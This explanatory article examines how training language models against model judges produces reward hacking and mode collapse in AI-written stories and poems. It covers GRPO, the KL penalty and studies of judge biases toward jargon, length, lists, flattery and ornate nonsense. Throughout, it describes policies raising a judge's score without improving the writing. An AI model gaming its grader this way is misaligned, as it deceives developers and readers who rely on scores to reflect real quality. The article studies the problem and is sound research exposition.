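# Reward hacking of model judges as a cause of mode collapse in AI writing

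## How a language model is trained to write for a model judge

A large language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, drawing each from probabilities that it computes from the text so far. Developers first train it to predict the next token across a very large body of existing text, then fine-tune it on example answers until it follows instructions. The next step is usually reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers, a grader scores them, and the training program adjusts the model to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. When the task is a story or a poem, the grader is usually another model.

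If the grader favors features that don't make writing better, the model can raise its score by producing them while its writing stays the same or gets worse. Researchers call this reward hacking. Readers also complain that AI prose and verse repeat the same words, openings and plots, a narrowing that researchers call mode collapse. Reward hacking sometimes causes this repetition, but a training run can produce either one without the other.

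Reinforcement learning has its own name for the model in training, the policy. The model that grades the policy's text is the judge.

### Why a story needs a judge

For arithmetic, a few lines of code can compare the policy's answer with the right one, and for programming, the checker can run the policy's code against tests. A script can also count the lines of a sonnet, but no such program can check whether a sonnet or a story is good. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for judges of creative writing, attributes this difficulty to the lack of ground truth for open-ended narratives.

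Training produces too many stories for people to grade. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) describes a creative-writing run that used a batch of 512 stories at each training step. Over 200 steps, that is roughly a hundred thousand stories to grade. So developers collect a fixed set of human opinions beforehand, or sometimes none at all, and have a model do the grading.

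### The training loop

A standard recipe for this stage is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical problems. Applied to fiction, it goes like this:

1. The training program picks a prompt, say a request for a short story about a lighthouse keeper. (In practice it handles a batch of prompts at once.)
2. The policy writes a group of rollouts, which are separate attempts at the same prompt. They differ because the policy samples its tokens at random. *DeepSeekMath* used groups of 64, Baldo and colleagues groups of 16.
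3. The judge scores each rollout. The score is the reward.
4. The program compares each rollout's reward with the average for its group. The difference is the rollout's advantage.
5. The program updates the policy's weights so that rollouts with a positive advantage become more probable and those with a negative advantage less so. Then it picks a new prompt, and the slightly altered policy writes again.

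For a group of $G$ rollouts with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the advantage of rollout $i$ is

$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} r_j$$

The original version in *DeepSeekMath* also divides this difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, a step that Baldo and colleagues leave out. If four stories score 7, 6, 6 and 5, the mean is 6 and subtraction alone gives advantages of +1, 0, 0 and −1. If they score 6.1, 6.0, 6.0 and 5.9, the best and worst get advantages of only +0.1 and −0.1. Dividing by the standard deviation gives the best and worst about +1.4 and −1.4 in both groups, so the small differences in score push the policy as hard as the large ones. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this effect as a bias towards prompts on which the rewards hardly vary.

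GRPO assigns the same advantage to every token in a story, whether the token is part of an inspired sentence or a stock phrase, because a single score doesn't show which words raised or lowered it. A clipping rule limits how much the policy can gain in one update by changing the probability of any token. This keeps each update small, but the changes can accumulate over a great many updates.

### Three kinds of judge

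A reward model is a language model with an extra layer that outputs one number for a whole text. Developers fit it to preference pairs: a person reads two texts written for the same prompt and picks one. The usual fitting method assumes a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons:

$$P(y^+ \succ y^- \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y^+) - r(x, y^-)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

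Here $x$ is the prompt, $y^+$ the text that the person chose, $y^-$ the text that the person rejected, and $r$ the reward model's score. The function $\sigma$ turns the gap between the scores into a probability. Equal scores give each text an even chance of being chosen, a lead of one point gives the higher-scoring text a 73% chance, and a lead of two points gives it 88%. Fitting adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Since only the gap enters the formula, a score of 6 means nothing by itself. GRPO suits such a judge because it also uses only the differences between answers to one prompt.

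Fein and colleagues trained reward models for fiction on 43,827 pairs of stories from Reddit, and the models matched human preferences 78% of the time on a separate test set. Some of the mismatches must occur because readers differ, but the policy learns from the reward model's scores regardless of why they depart from the human labels.

An LLM judge needs no fitting. The developer writes instructions for a general language model and gives it either one text to mark or two to compare. Lambert reprints an influential prompt of this type from the chat benchmark MT-Bench. The model is told to compare answers impartially on qualities such as helpfulness, depth and creativity, and not to be swayed by their order or length, presumably because judges can be. If the judge compares texts, the training program has to convert the verdicts into numbers, for example by counting how many others in its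 group a rollout beats. In the *LitBench* tests in 2025, the best off-the-shelf LLM judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, agreed with people 73% of the time. Newer models may well do better.

A developer can also give the LLM judge a rubric, a written list of criteria to check one by one. Often another language model drafts a separate list for each prompt and assigns weights to the items. Lambert gives the example of a request for five obscure artifacts to put in a museum exhibit on ancient mysteries. One criterion requires exactly five artifacts, which anyone can count. Another requires a sense of intrigue and mystery that fits the theme, and the rubric labels this a hard rule too. The judge still has to decide what counts as intrigue, so its taste still affects how it scores individual items. Baldo and colleagues point out that a rubric also covers only what its writers thought to include. They argue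 that reward models therefore remain valuable for open-ended work, because human choices can carry information that is hard to put into words.

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a survey, treats every such judge as a form of lossy compression. The judge reduces everything a reader might care about to one number, so texts that a reader would rank far apart can receive the same score. The errors have different origins in different kinds of judge. A reward model learns superficial features that happened to go with human approval in its preference pairs, such as an authoritative tone or neat formatting, while an LLM judge has blind spots and linguistic biases from its own training.

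### Holding the policy near its starting point

Developers know that the judge is imperfect, and they usually do not let the policy chase its score without restraint. They keep a frozen copy of the model as it was before reinforcement learning, the reference model, and charge the policy for moving away from it:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

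The expression on the left is the average reward of the policy $\pi$ over the training prompts. The term on the right is the KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The program estimates this divergence by averaging $\log \pi(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$ over texts that the policy has written. A story that the policy is 100 times more likely to write than the reference model is contributes $\log 100$, or about 4.6. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty. A large $\beta$ keeps the policy close to the reference model, and with $\beta = 0$ there is no penalty for moving away from it to raise the judge's score. *DeepSeekMath* used 0.04.

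The penalty is largest when the policy favours text that the reference model would almost never produce, such as gibberish that scores well. It does much less to preserve text that the policy has stopped writing. The objective can narrow a model's output even when the judge is sound.

### Reward hacking and mode collapse

Reward hacking means raising the judge's score without improving the writing, or while making it worse. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) reserves the related term overoptimization for the regime where a higher score from the judge goes with strictly lower true quality. The broader definition is more useful for writing, since a phrase can raise the judge's score in every story without visibly harming any one of them.

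Reward hacking also differs from overfitting, in which a model memorises its training examples and does badly on new ones. A policy that hacks its judge will still do so on prompts it has never seen. According to Lambert, the policy really has improved at what the score measures, but that is the wrong thing to measure.

Mode collapse is the narrowing of a model's outputs to a few of the many words, forms or plots it could produce. According to the web page *Generative AI mode collapse*, one reason the problem has lasted so long is that the training that causes it often improves the default answer, while the loss of variety is visible only across many texts.

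Reward hacking can occur without mode collapse. Suppose a judge overrates length, and the policy learns to pad every story. If the padding differs each time, the stories can stay as varied as before. Mode collapse can also occur without reward hacking. Suppose a judge scores every story accurately, and the policy writes the same superb story about a lighthouse keeper whenever anyone asks for a story. Each copy deserves its score, although a reader who saw fifty of them would object to the repetition.

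Reward hacking leads to mode collapse when the quirk that raises the judge's score is a fixed item, such as a word, an opening line or a type of ending. The easiest way for the model to score well is then to write the same thing every time.

### Testing for reward hacking

Researchers can't detect a judge's errors from its own scores, so the standard test for reward hacking also tracks scores from an outside evaluator during training. This evaluator is either a human panel or a model that plays no part in the training. If both scores rise, the policy appears to be improving. If the training judge's score keeps rising while the outside evaluator's falls, the policy is hacking the judge.

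*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) is the classic study comparing a policy's score on the reward model it is trained against with its score on a separate one. Lambert describes an experiment from earlier in 2022 in which Bai and colleagues split a set of preference data in half, fitted one reward model to each half and trained a policy on only one of them. After about 150,000 training samples, gains on that reward model stopped carrying over to the other. Gao and colleagues made the comparison systematic. Human labels were too expensive for that, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" standard in place of people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of texts, and they used those labels to fit smaller proxy reward models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised policies against the proxies while also recording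 the gold score.

The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score went on climbing. For reinforcement learning the gold score followed the curve

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence between the policy and its starting point, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted to the results (this $\beta$ has nothing to do with the penalty coefficient above). Setting the slope to zero puts the peak at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. Up to that distance, optimising against the flawed judge does good, and beyond it each further gain on the proxy costs real quality. Larger proxies and more preference data gave better gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies hardly beat chance.

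If a proxy's errors were only well-behaved random noise added to the true score, optimising against it would bring smaller gains than the proxy scores indicated, but Gao and colleagues show that the true score would never fall. Because it did fall, either the noise was not well-behaved or the proxies had systematic errors that a policy could find and exploit. A judge that overrates text containing a particular phrase would have a systematic error.

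They also found that, at any given distance from the starting point, policies trained with the KL penalty had the same gold score as policies trained without it. The penalty only made training settle sooner, with much the same effect as stopping the run early. They warn that this finding may depend on their settings.

Baldo and colleagues apply the test to fiction. Their training judge is a reward model from *LitBench*, and their outside evaluator is the public benchmark EQ-Bench Creative Writing. They treat a falling benchmark score alongside a rising reward as the sign of hacking. This method can't detect hacking if the outside evaluator favors the same qualities as the training judge, because both scores will rise together. Any evaluator that grades texts one at a time, human or not, can also miss mode collapse completely, since each of the fifty identical lighthouse stories would get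 full marks.

### What collapse looks like in a million poems

Seeing mode collapse requires reading many outputs. Matthews and Hamilton did this for English verse in *Language Models are Lazy Poets* (October 2026). They paired each of 15 poetic forms with each of 248 subjects and had 19 models each write a request for every pair, so that the results would not depend on a single wording. Sixteen open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, then wrote 1.13 million poems in response.

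The word "light" appears in more than 40% of every model's poems, whatever the subject. GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, used "quiet" in 66% of its poems. The Ministral family, from the French company Mistral, opened 16.8% of its poems with "in twilight's hush". Nobody had asked for titles, but eleven models produced a total of 1,219 poems called "The Weight of Light".

Human poets have favourite words too, so Matthews and Hamilton compared the models' poems with 1,442 poems from the Poetry Foundation's collection. The most common 1% of content words make up about 25% of word occurrences in the human poems and between 46% and 62% in the models' poems, counting each word once per poem. Matthews and Hamilton call the comparison rough because the human sample is small, unbalanced and the work of published poets. Sample size probably explains part of the gap, because a bigger corpus collects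 more rare words and its top 1% therefore contains more words. The use of one opening phrase in every sixth generated poem is harder to explain this way.

The models had ample vocabulary. Even the smallest Qwen3 model, the weakest rhymer among them, rhymed 3,794 different words at close range. The variety comes from a long tail of words that the models seldom use, which is why the paper calls them lazy rather than incapable.

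Matthews and Hamilton measure repetition but do not establish its cause. They list reward hacking and training on text written by other models among the mechanisms that other researchers have proposed, but they test neither. They sampled only the finished models, so their figures cannot show whether "light" became so common during reinforcement learning or before it. Some habits are specific to one family of models. Google's Gemma 3 models use "plea" in 26% to 53% of their poems, and no other model uses it in more than 2%. Something in how Google made Gemma must account for this difference. The cause could be a judge that gave higher scores to poems containing the word, or training examples that used it often.

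## What model judges wrongly prefer in prose

Researchers can test whether a judge overrates a word like "plea" without training a policy against that judge. They take a text, write a second version that differs in one respect, and have the judge score both. If the judge consistently prefers one version, they still need to check whether readers prefer it too. *Judging the Judges* (2026) defines bias as "a systematic preference that human readers do not share".

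*Judging the Judges* tested whether five LLM judges preferred text in Markdown (headings, bullet points, bold type) to plain prose with the same content. On the 30 pairs that people also read, four of the judges chose Markdown more often than the people did. GPT-4o chose it about as often as they did, so its preference for Markdown may not be an error. The gap for any one judge is uncertain, though, because the sample is small and the annotators agreed with one another barely more often than chance.

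### Heilig's test with literary nonsense

The theologian Christoph Heilig ran a test of this kind on literary prose. In August 2025, the month OpenAI released GPT-5, he argued that the model's fiction sounded literary but often made no sense. Anthropic's Claude nevertheless rated such passages as literature. Heilig argued that OpenAI had optimised GPT-5 to produce text that other language models would rate highly, whether or not people found it coherent. If he is right, GPT-5's strange prose is a product of reward hacking.

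The Star's *ChatGPT's taste for literary nonsense sparks alarm* reported in March 2026 on a later experiment by Heilig. He started from three plain sentences: a man walks down a street, it is raining, he sees a surveillance camera. He then made increasingly far-fetched versions by adding bodily references, film noir atmosphere and technical jargon, and asked OpenAI's models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, to rate the literary quality of each version out of 10. One of the most extreme versions ends "eschaton pooling in existential void beneath fluorescent hum. Photons whispering prayers". The models consistently rated nonsense of this sort above the plain text, even with their reasoning features switched on. Adding nonsense to an argument could also raise or lower their assessment of the argument.

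Heilig repeated the tests many times, but The Star gives no exact number of trials and no average scores, so its report shows the direction of the effect, not its size. It also mentions no human ratings of the same sentences. That hardly matters for the extreme versions, but the starting text is so bare that many readers might welcome the little atmosphere the milder versions add. Henry Shevlin, an AI researcher at Cambridge who took no part in the work, told AFP that such phrases can short-circuit a model's judgment, but he doubted that people are very different.

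The experiment does not show how OpenAI trained GPT-5. A model judges and writes with the same weights, so it could both write about whispering photons and rate such writing highly even if no judge had ever graded its fiction. Claude's approval suggests that the preference isn't limited to OpenAI's models. This fits Heilig's explanation, but both companies' models could also have learned similar ideas of what is literary from similar text. Heilig also thinks that such effects can pass from one model version to the next as companies use models to judge other models' output. The effect persisted up to GPT-5.4, which is consistent with this, but any cause the versions shared would produce the same pattern.

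After August, Heilig noticed GPT describing some of his test phrases as a "literary experiment" and inferred that someone at OpenAI had modified the chatbot to recognise them. The Star quotes no response from OpenAI.

### How often judges agree with readers of stories

*LitBench* compares LLM judges with human readers, which the reports of Heilig's experiment do not, but it uses ordinary stories rather than nonsense. Its test set has 2,480 pairs of stories from the Reddit forum r/WritingPrompts. In each pair, the story with more upvotes counts as the one readers preferred, so a judge that guessed would score 50%. Fein and colleagues showed each pair to the LLM judges in both orders and averaged the results to cancel out any effect of order.

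| Judge | Agreement with Reddit votes |
|---|---|
| Reward model trained on *LitBench* | 78% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 73.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 71.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 70.2% |
| o4-mini | 70.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 70.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 67.5% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 65.7% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 63.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 59.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 58.1% |

DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before answering, beat DeepSeek-V3 by only one point, a gap that could easily be chance with this many pairs. Fein and colleagues also trained judges to name the better story directly, and these did about as well as the best reward model. When they trained such judges to write a rationale first, accuracy fell to 72%.

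The 78% was measured on stories written by people, whereas a judge used in training grades stories written by a model. Fein and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, then asked crowd workers to compare the stories the reward model scored highest and lowest. The workers preferred the highest-scoring story 56.4% of the time. Readers often disagree, so no judge could have come close to 100%, but the best and worst of 64 stories should be easier to tell apart than most pairs. On five outside benchmarks, made up mostly of edited language model drafts, the reward model scored 67% on one and between 47% and 54% on the other four. These results make it a weak basis for reinforcement learning, and Baldo and colleagues trained their policy against a reward model from the same project.

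*Measuring AI "Slop" in Text* (2025) found similarly uneven results for a different reward model, trained to score writing quality in general. The correlation between its scores and the number of faults human annotators marked was 0.48 on news articles but only 0.19 on texts from MS MARCO, a question-answering dataset. The two measures therefore shared about 23% of their variation on the news articles and 4% on MS MARCO.

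### How an accurate judge can still be biased

An agreement rate shows how often a judge is wrong, but not whether its errors have anything in common. In the Reddit data, before Fein and colleagues corrected for length, readers preferred the longer story in 65.25% of pairs. A program that only counted words would therefore have matched readers' choices almost two-thirds of the time.

Much better judges can also have hidden biases. Suppose a judge grades 1,000 pairs of stories. In 900 of them, the word "quiet" appears in both stories or in neither, and the judge agrees with readers on 80% of these. In the other 100, only one story contains the word. Readers don't care about it and choose that story 50 times, but the judge chooses it every time. The judge therefore agrees with readers on 720 + 50 = 770 pairs, or 77%, instead of the 80% it would have reached without the bias. This three-point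 loss would be hard to notice in a benchmark score, but the judge's 50 mistakes on those 100 pairs all favour the same word, so they are a systematic error that a policy can exploit.

The choice of test pairs can further hide a bias. If "quiet" adds a small fixed bonus to a story's score, the bonus will decide only comparisons between stories of similar quality. Fein and colleagues dropped pairs in which the vote counts differed by less than 25%, which sensibly removes noise but leaves pairs with a fairly clear winner. One policy's attempts at the same prompt will usually be closer in quality, so a small bonus will decide more of those comparisons.

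A judge's consistency is only weak evidence that its preferences are sound. *SAGE* (2026) used a single model, GPT-5-mini, to rate literary texts, and reports more than 94% agreement between the ratings after several rounds of checking. Such high agreement rules out careless grading, but a judge that always overrated "quiet" would agree with itself just as often.

### Length, lists, jargon and flattery

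*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) measured five preferences separately, using answers to questions rather than fiction. For each question, a language model rewrote an answer by GPT-4o to exaggerate one feature, then rewrote the result to remove that feature, so that both versions in each pair were rewrites. In the jargon example, a plain remark about exercise and healthy blood pressure becomes one about "hemodynamic homeostasis". Four reward models and three LLM judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) compared the versions. For each feature, three people also judged each of 100 pairs, and the majority view counted as the human preference.

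The models chose the version with a list 89.5% of the time and the wordier version 60.1% of the time. Across all five features, they disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of comparisons. For jargon and for vagueness (many broad claims in place of a few specific ones), the reward models disagreed with people on more than half the pairs, which is worse than chance. The LLM judges chose answers that flattered the user roughly 75% to 85% of the time, while people did so about half the time. Reward models and people disagreed least about lists, at about 15%, because people liked lists too.

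These percentages measure how often a judge prefers the exaggerated version, not by how much. A judge that adds a hundredth of a point for lists could have the same 89.5% rate as one that adds two points.

Results from question answering apply only partly to fiction. Short stories rarely use bullet points, so a bias towards them matters little, but the preference for length also appears in fiction. When Fein and colleagues trained a reward model on pairs of Reddit stories without balancing them for length, it strongly preferred the longer story in most cases. Judges don't favour length everywhere, though. *LLM-REVal* (2025) found that LLM judges reviewing research papers preferred those written by language models, even though these were shorter than the human-written papers and had shorter sentences and paragraphs.

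Some of the preferences that researchers list also seem to conflict. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tests judges for a bias towards specific detail, including numbers and complex terminology, by altering 500 human-labelled pairs for each type of bias. Bharadwaj and colleagues found a bias towards vagueness. One judge could have both biases, since an answer can seem knowledgeable either by touching on everything or by including an impressive figure.

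Bharadwaj and colleagues did not test self-praise, which is different from flattering the user. The nearest evidence concerns how judges treat work by models from their own company. *Same Text, Different Filename* (2026) presented judges with identical texts under different author labels. On human writing, the Anthropic judge scored texts labelled as a rival model's work 0.279 higher on the study's scale, while the Google judge scored them 0.175 lower. When model-written texts carried a neutral label, judges except Claude Sonnet tended to score their own family's writing higher than expected. This last result is more relevant to training, where the judge normally sees no author's name, but it may come partly from a more general preference for familiar text.

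### Ornate and difficult wording

The evidence on ornament is mixed. The machine-written papers in *LLM-REVal* were shorter than the human papers and used longer words and a more varied vocabulary, nearly twice as varied by one measure. Their length may explain some of that variety, since shorter texts repeat fewer words. A separate experiment is more informative because it kept the content fixed while a language model reworded human papers paragraph by paragraph. The average review score rose from 5.69 to 5.94 after the model had polished 40% of the text. The judges evidently responded to phrasing, although some of the polished paragraphs may really have been easier to read.

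In *What is Good?*, Moëll (2026) weakened particular features of literary passages, such as vocabulary, rhythm, voice and sentence structure, to see which changes affected the scores of reasoning models. The scores responded mainly to structure and less to word choice, whereas in Heilig's experiment exotic vocabulary pushed the ratings up. The two results may be compatible, because removing fine words from a well-built passage could have little effect on a judge's score even if adding them to a bare one easily raises it. Heilig's extreme versions also break up the grammar of the original, so he changed more than the vocabulary.

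Moëll also compared the models' scores with the reasons they gave, and the two did not always match. Changing a story and scoring it again is therefore a more reliable way to find out what a judge prefers than asking it to explain its score.

### Where the preferences come from

Reward models' wrong preferences come partly from the preference data they are trained on. Fein and colleagues showed this for length by changing the data and retraining the same small model. Bharadwaj and colleagues looked at 2,500 examples from the dataset that all four of their reward models had been trained on. When only one of the two answers contained a list, annotators had chosen that answer 65.5% of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%.

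A lean of 54.4% looks too slight to matter, but the Bradley–Terry formula shows how it can grow. Suppose a reward model learns about jargon only from those pairs and treats it as a fixed bonus. The bonus that best fits the annotators' choices is

$$\log\frac{0.544}{0.456} \approx 0.18$$

Any clear difference in quality will outweigh the 0.18 points for jargon, but when two answers are otherwise equal, the judge always scores the one with jargon higher. Annotators preferred jargon in only 54% of such cases. Real reward models are less consistent than this, but they also exaggerate the preference for lists, which annotators favored 65.5% of the time and the models 89.5%.

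The annotators may not have liked jargon at all. In ordinary data, technical terms often come with expertise, so people who chose the more expert answer would also have chosen the jargon. In the rewritten pairs, where little else differed, the five features correlated slightly negatively with human choices (−0.12 on average) and positively with the reward model's (+0.36). So a judge can learn the wrong preference even when every annotator chose sensibly.

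The origin of LLM judges' preferences is harder to trace. Pretraining might teach the judges to associate rare words and noir atmosphere with literature, but teach them less well to recognize when a sentence has stopped making sense. This would explain Heilig's results, but so would later training on human or machine preferences. Tests on finished models can't separate these explanations. That would require comparing how a model judges the same texts before and after its preference training, which the studies described here did not do.

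The grading prompt is easier to examine because the developer wrote it. In one prompt, Fein and colleagues told the judge to look for imagery, defined as "vivid descriptions and sensory details", along with tension, pattern, energy and insight. In another, they asked which story would get more upvotes on Reddit. A judge following the imagery criterion has a reason to give the fluorescent hum some credit. But when Fein and colleagues looked for features that predicted the Reddit votes, vivid sensory description of pain, illness or death counted slightly against a story, while a protagonist's detailed inner thoughts counted in its favour. A model might also misread Heilig's request for a rating of "literary quality" as asking how literary the text sounds.

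An older experiment suggests that changing the prompt can remove a bias from one model judge but leave much of it in another. *Large Language Models are biased to overestimate profoundness* (2023) had models rate pseudo-profound sentences, which sound deep but mean nothing, using ten different prompts. GPT-4 generally overrated them. When the prompt included example ratings, GPT-4's scores were statistically indistinguishable from human ratings, and it no longer rated the sentences as profound. The other models' ratings also changed, but not enough for them to recognise the sentences as empty.

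GPT-5 can also flag difficult language when asked to look for faults. In *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text*, it checked articles for one listed fault at a time, and jargon was among the faults it flagged most often. A model that flags jargon under such a prompt may still reward it when asked only for a mark out of 10.

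## How a small preference becomes a habit in every text

A judge's bias of a fraction of a point can change most of what a policy writes, because training applies it thousands of times. Suppose a judge adds half a point to any story in which a character lets out a breath she didn't know she was holding. The policy writes 16 otherwise equally good stories about a lighthouse keeper, and one happens to contain the held breath. That story scores 10.5 and the other 15 score 10.

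### One group of 16 stories

The mean score is 10.03, so the held-breath story has an advantage of about +0.47 and each of the others about −0.03. GRPO makes that story more probable and the rest slightly less so. The prompt doesn't mention the held-breath line, the developer may never have noticed that the judge scores it higher, and the policy produced it only because sampling is random.

In later groups the line is a little more common. Once eight of the 16 stories have it, those with the line get an advantage of +0.25 and those without it get −0.25. Once 15 have it, the one story without it gets −0.47, so training discourages leaving the line out. When all 16 have it, every advantage is zero, and training neither encourages nor discourages the line. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu, 2026) shows that the advantages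 in a group always sum to zero, and that a prompt whose rollouts all score the same contributes nothing to the update.

If the program also divided by the standard deviation, the first pair of advantages would be +3.87 and −0.26. Even a bonus of a hundredth of a point would give the same two numbers, as long as the stories' scores did not differ for any other reason.

In practice, the stories also differ in quality. If those differences make scores vary with a standard deviation of one point, a half-point advantage for the held-breath line means that a story with it outscores a story without it only about 64% of the time. Someone reading a few groups would hardly notice the preference. But if the line started out in 2% of stories, a run as large as the one by Baldo and colleagues would produce about two thousand examples of it, even if it never became more common. Across that many stories,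 the differences in quality mostly average out, while the half-point advantage does not.

### Credit for the whole text

GRPO gives every token in a story the same advantage, so the held breath, the keeper's name, the weather and the choice of tense all get +0.47. Mishra and colleagues describe the same effect in step-by-step reasoning. If a solution succeeds because of one correct step in the middle, the update reinforces its irrelevant preamble and filler just as much as that step.

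Most of this misplaced credit averages out. A name that is equally common in stories with and without the held breath will gain in some groups and lose in others. But the credit doesn't average out for features that regularly accompany the line. If 60% of held-breath stories are in the present tense, compared with 20% of the others, present-tense stories will score higher on average, even though tense itself doesn't affect the judge's scores. Training will then make the present tense more common too.

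Baldo and colleagues trained a policy that reasoned before it wrote, using a reward model that graded only the finished story. The share of reasoning traces that named r/WritingPrompts, the forum the prompts came from, still rose from 1% to 59%. GRPO would reinforce this habit whether naming the forum helped the policy write stories that the reward model liked or only accompanied them.

### How far the habit can spread

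The group of 16 shows which way training pushes but not where it stops. That depends on the KL penalty. For a single prompt, with $R(y)$ as the judge's score for text $y$, the objective is

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,R(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}$$

To find the policy that maximises it, define a new distribution

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{R(y)}{\beta}\right)$$

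where $Z$ is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives $R(y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)} + \beta\log Z$. Put this into the objective and the terms in $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ cancel, leaving

$$-\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*) + \beta\log Z$$

$\log Z$ does not depend on the policy. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best policy is $\pi^*$. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) includes a similar proof of this standard result. Under $\pi^*$, each text's probability is its probability under the reference model multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its score.

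Nobody can compute $Z$ for stories, because it is a sum over every possible text, but it drops out of any comparison between two of them. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, use this to write the ratio directly:

$$\log\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2)} + \frac{R(y_1)-R(y_2)}{\beta}$$

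They point out that with $\beta = 0.001$, which they call a commonly used value, a lead of 0.1 in reward makes one of two texts that started out equally probable more than $10^{43}$ times as probable as the other.

The same reasoning works for a feature such as the held breath if one adds up all the texts with it and all the texts without it. When the judge gives the feature a bonus $\delta$ and the rest of the score is distributed alike in both sets, the odds of the feature change by a simple factor:

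$$\frac{p^*}{1-p^*} = \frac{p_{\mathrm{ref}}}{1-p_{\mathrm{ref}}}\; e^{\delta/\beta}$$

Here $p_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the share of texts that have the feature before training and $p^*$ is the share at the optimum. The line about the held breath starts in 2% of stories, so its odds are 2 to 98, or about 0.02. With $\delta = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the factor is $e^5$, or about 148, which raises the odds to about 3 to 1, so about three in four stories contain the line after training.

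| Judge's bonus δ | Share at β = 0.5 | Share at β = 0.1 | Share at β = 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| 0.18 | 3% | 11% | 65% |
| 0.5 | 5% | 75% | over 99.9% |

All the shares in the table start from 2%. The bonus of 0.18 is the one calculated earlier for jargon. If the penalty is weak enough, this bonus puts a rare feature into most texts. Without a bonus, the share stays at 2% however weak the penalty is, because the optimum preserves the relative probabilities of texts that score the same.

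The present tense spreads as well. The bonus is the same for every held-breath story, so at the optimum 60% of them are still in the present tense, as are 20% of other stories. But held-breath stories now make up 75% of all stories instead of 2%, which raises the share in the present tense from 21% to 50%.

GX-Chen and colleagues checked their formula in a small simulation with two high-scoring options. One had a reward of 1.0 and the other 0.75, but the higher-reward option was almost seven times rarer under the reference model. The formula predicts that the two are equally likely when $\beta$ is about 0.132. The trained policies did switch from favouring the more common option at $\beta = 0.15$ to favouring the rarer one at $\beta = 0.10$, where the penalty is weaker. This confirms the algebra, but it is weaker evidence about real training runs because a toy problem is far easier to optimise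 than fiction.

### What the calculation assumes

The odds rule treats the bonus as independent of everything else the judge scores. If the held breath tends to appear in stories that score well for other reasons, it will spread faster than the rule predicts, and would spread even with no bonus. If it tends to appear in weak stories, their lower scores will offset some or all of the half point.

The rule also assumes that training reaches the optimum, which a run of a few hundred steps may not do. GRPO can reinforce only what the policy writes. A line found in 2% of stories will appear in about 28% of groups of 16, so training has many chances to reinforce it. A line that the reference model writes once in ten million stories would probably never appear in a run of a hundred thousand, even if the judge would have scored it highly. Training can also narrow a policy's output more than the rule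 predicts. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that this can happen even among outcomes with equal rewards.

The numbers also depend on details of the method. Dividing by the standard deviation rescales the bonus, so a standard deviation of 0.5 in a group's scores has the same effect as halving $\beta$. According to GX-Chen and colleagues, some methods, including GRPO, may in effect have used the KL divergence in the opposite direction, from the reference model to the policy. The optimum is then $\beta\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)/(\Lambda - R(y))$, where the constant $\Lambda$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. For otherwise equal stories, this version raises the probability of the held breath from 2% to about 80%, so the direction of the KL divergence makes little difference in this example.

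### The same bonus on every prompt

Each prompt has its own optimum, but a bonus for a fixed phrase multiplies that phrase's odds by the same factor of 148 for every prompt. If the held breath starts out in 10% of romances and 0.5% of comic sketches, it ends up in 94% of the romances and 43% of the sketches. A judge that rewarded well-chosen detail would favour lamp oil in the lighthouse story and something else in a story about a divorce. The held breath fits both, so a bonus for it makes unrelated stories more alike.

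The policy also uses the same weights for every prompt. At the start, about nine groups in a batch of 32 prompts would include the held breath, and their updates would all push towards it, while one group would push towards lamp oil. What the policy learns from those nine groups can then carry over to prompts that never produced the line during training.

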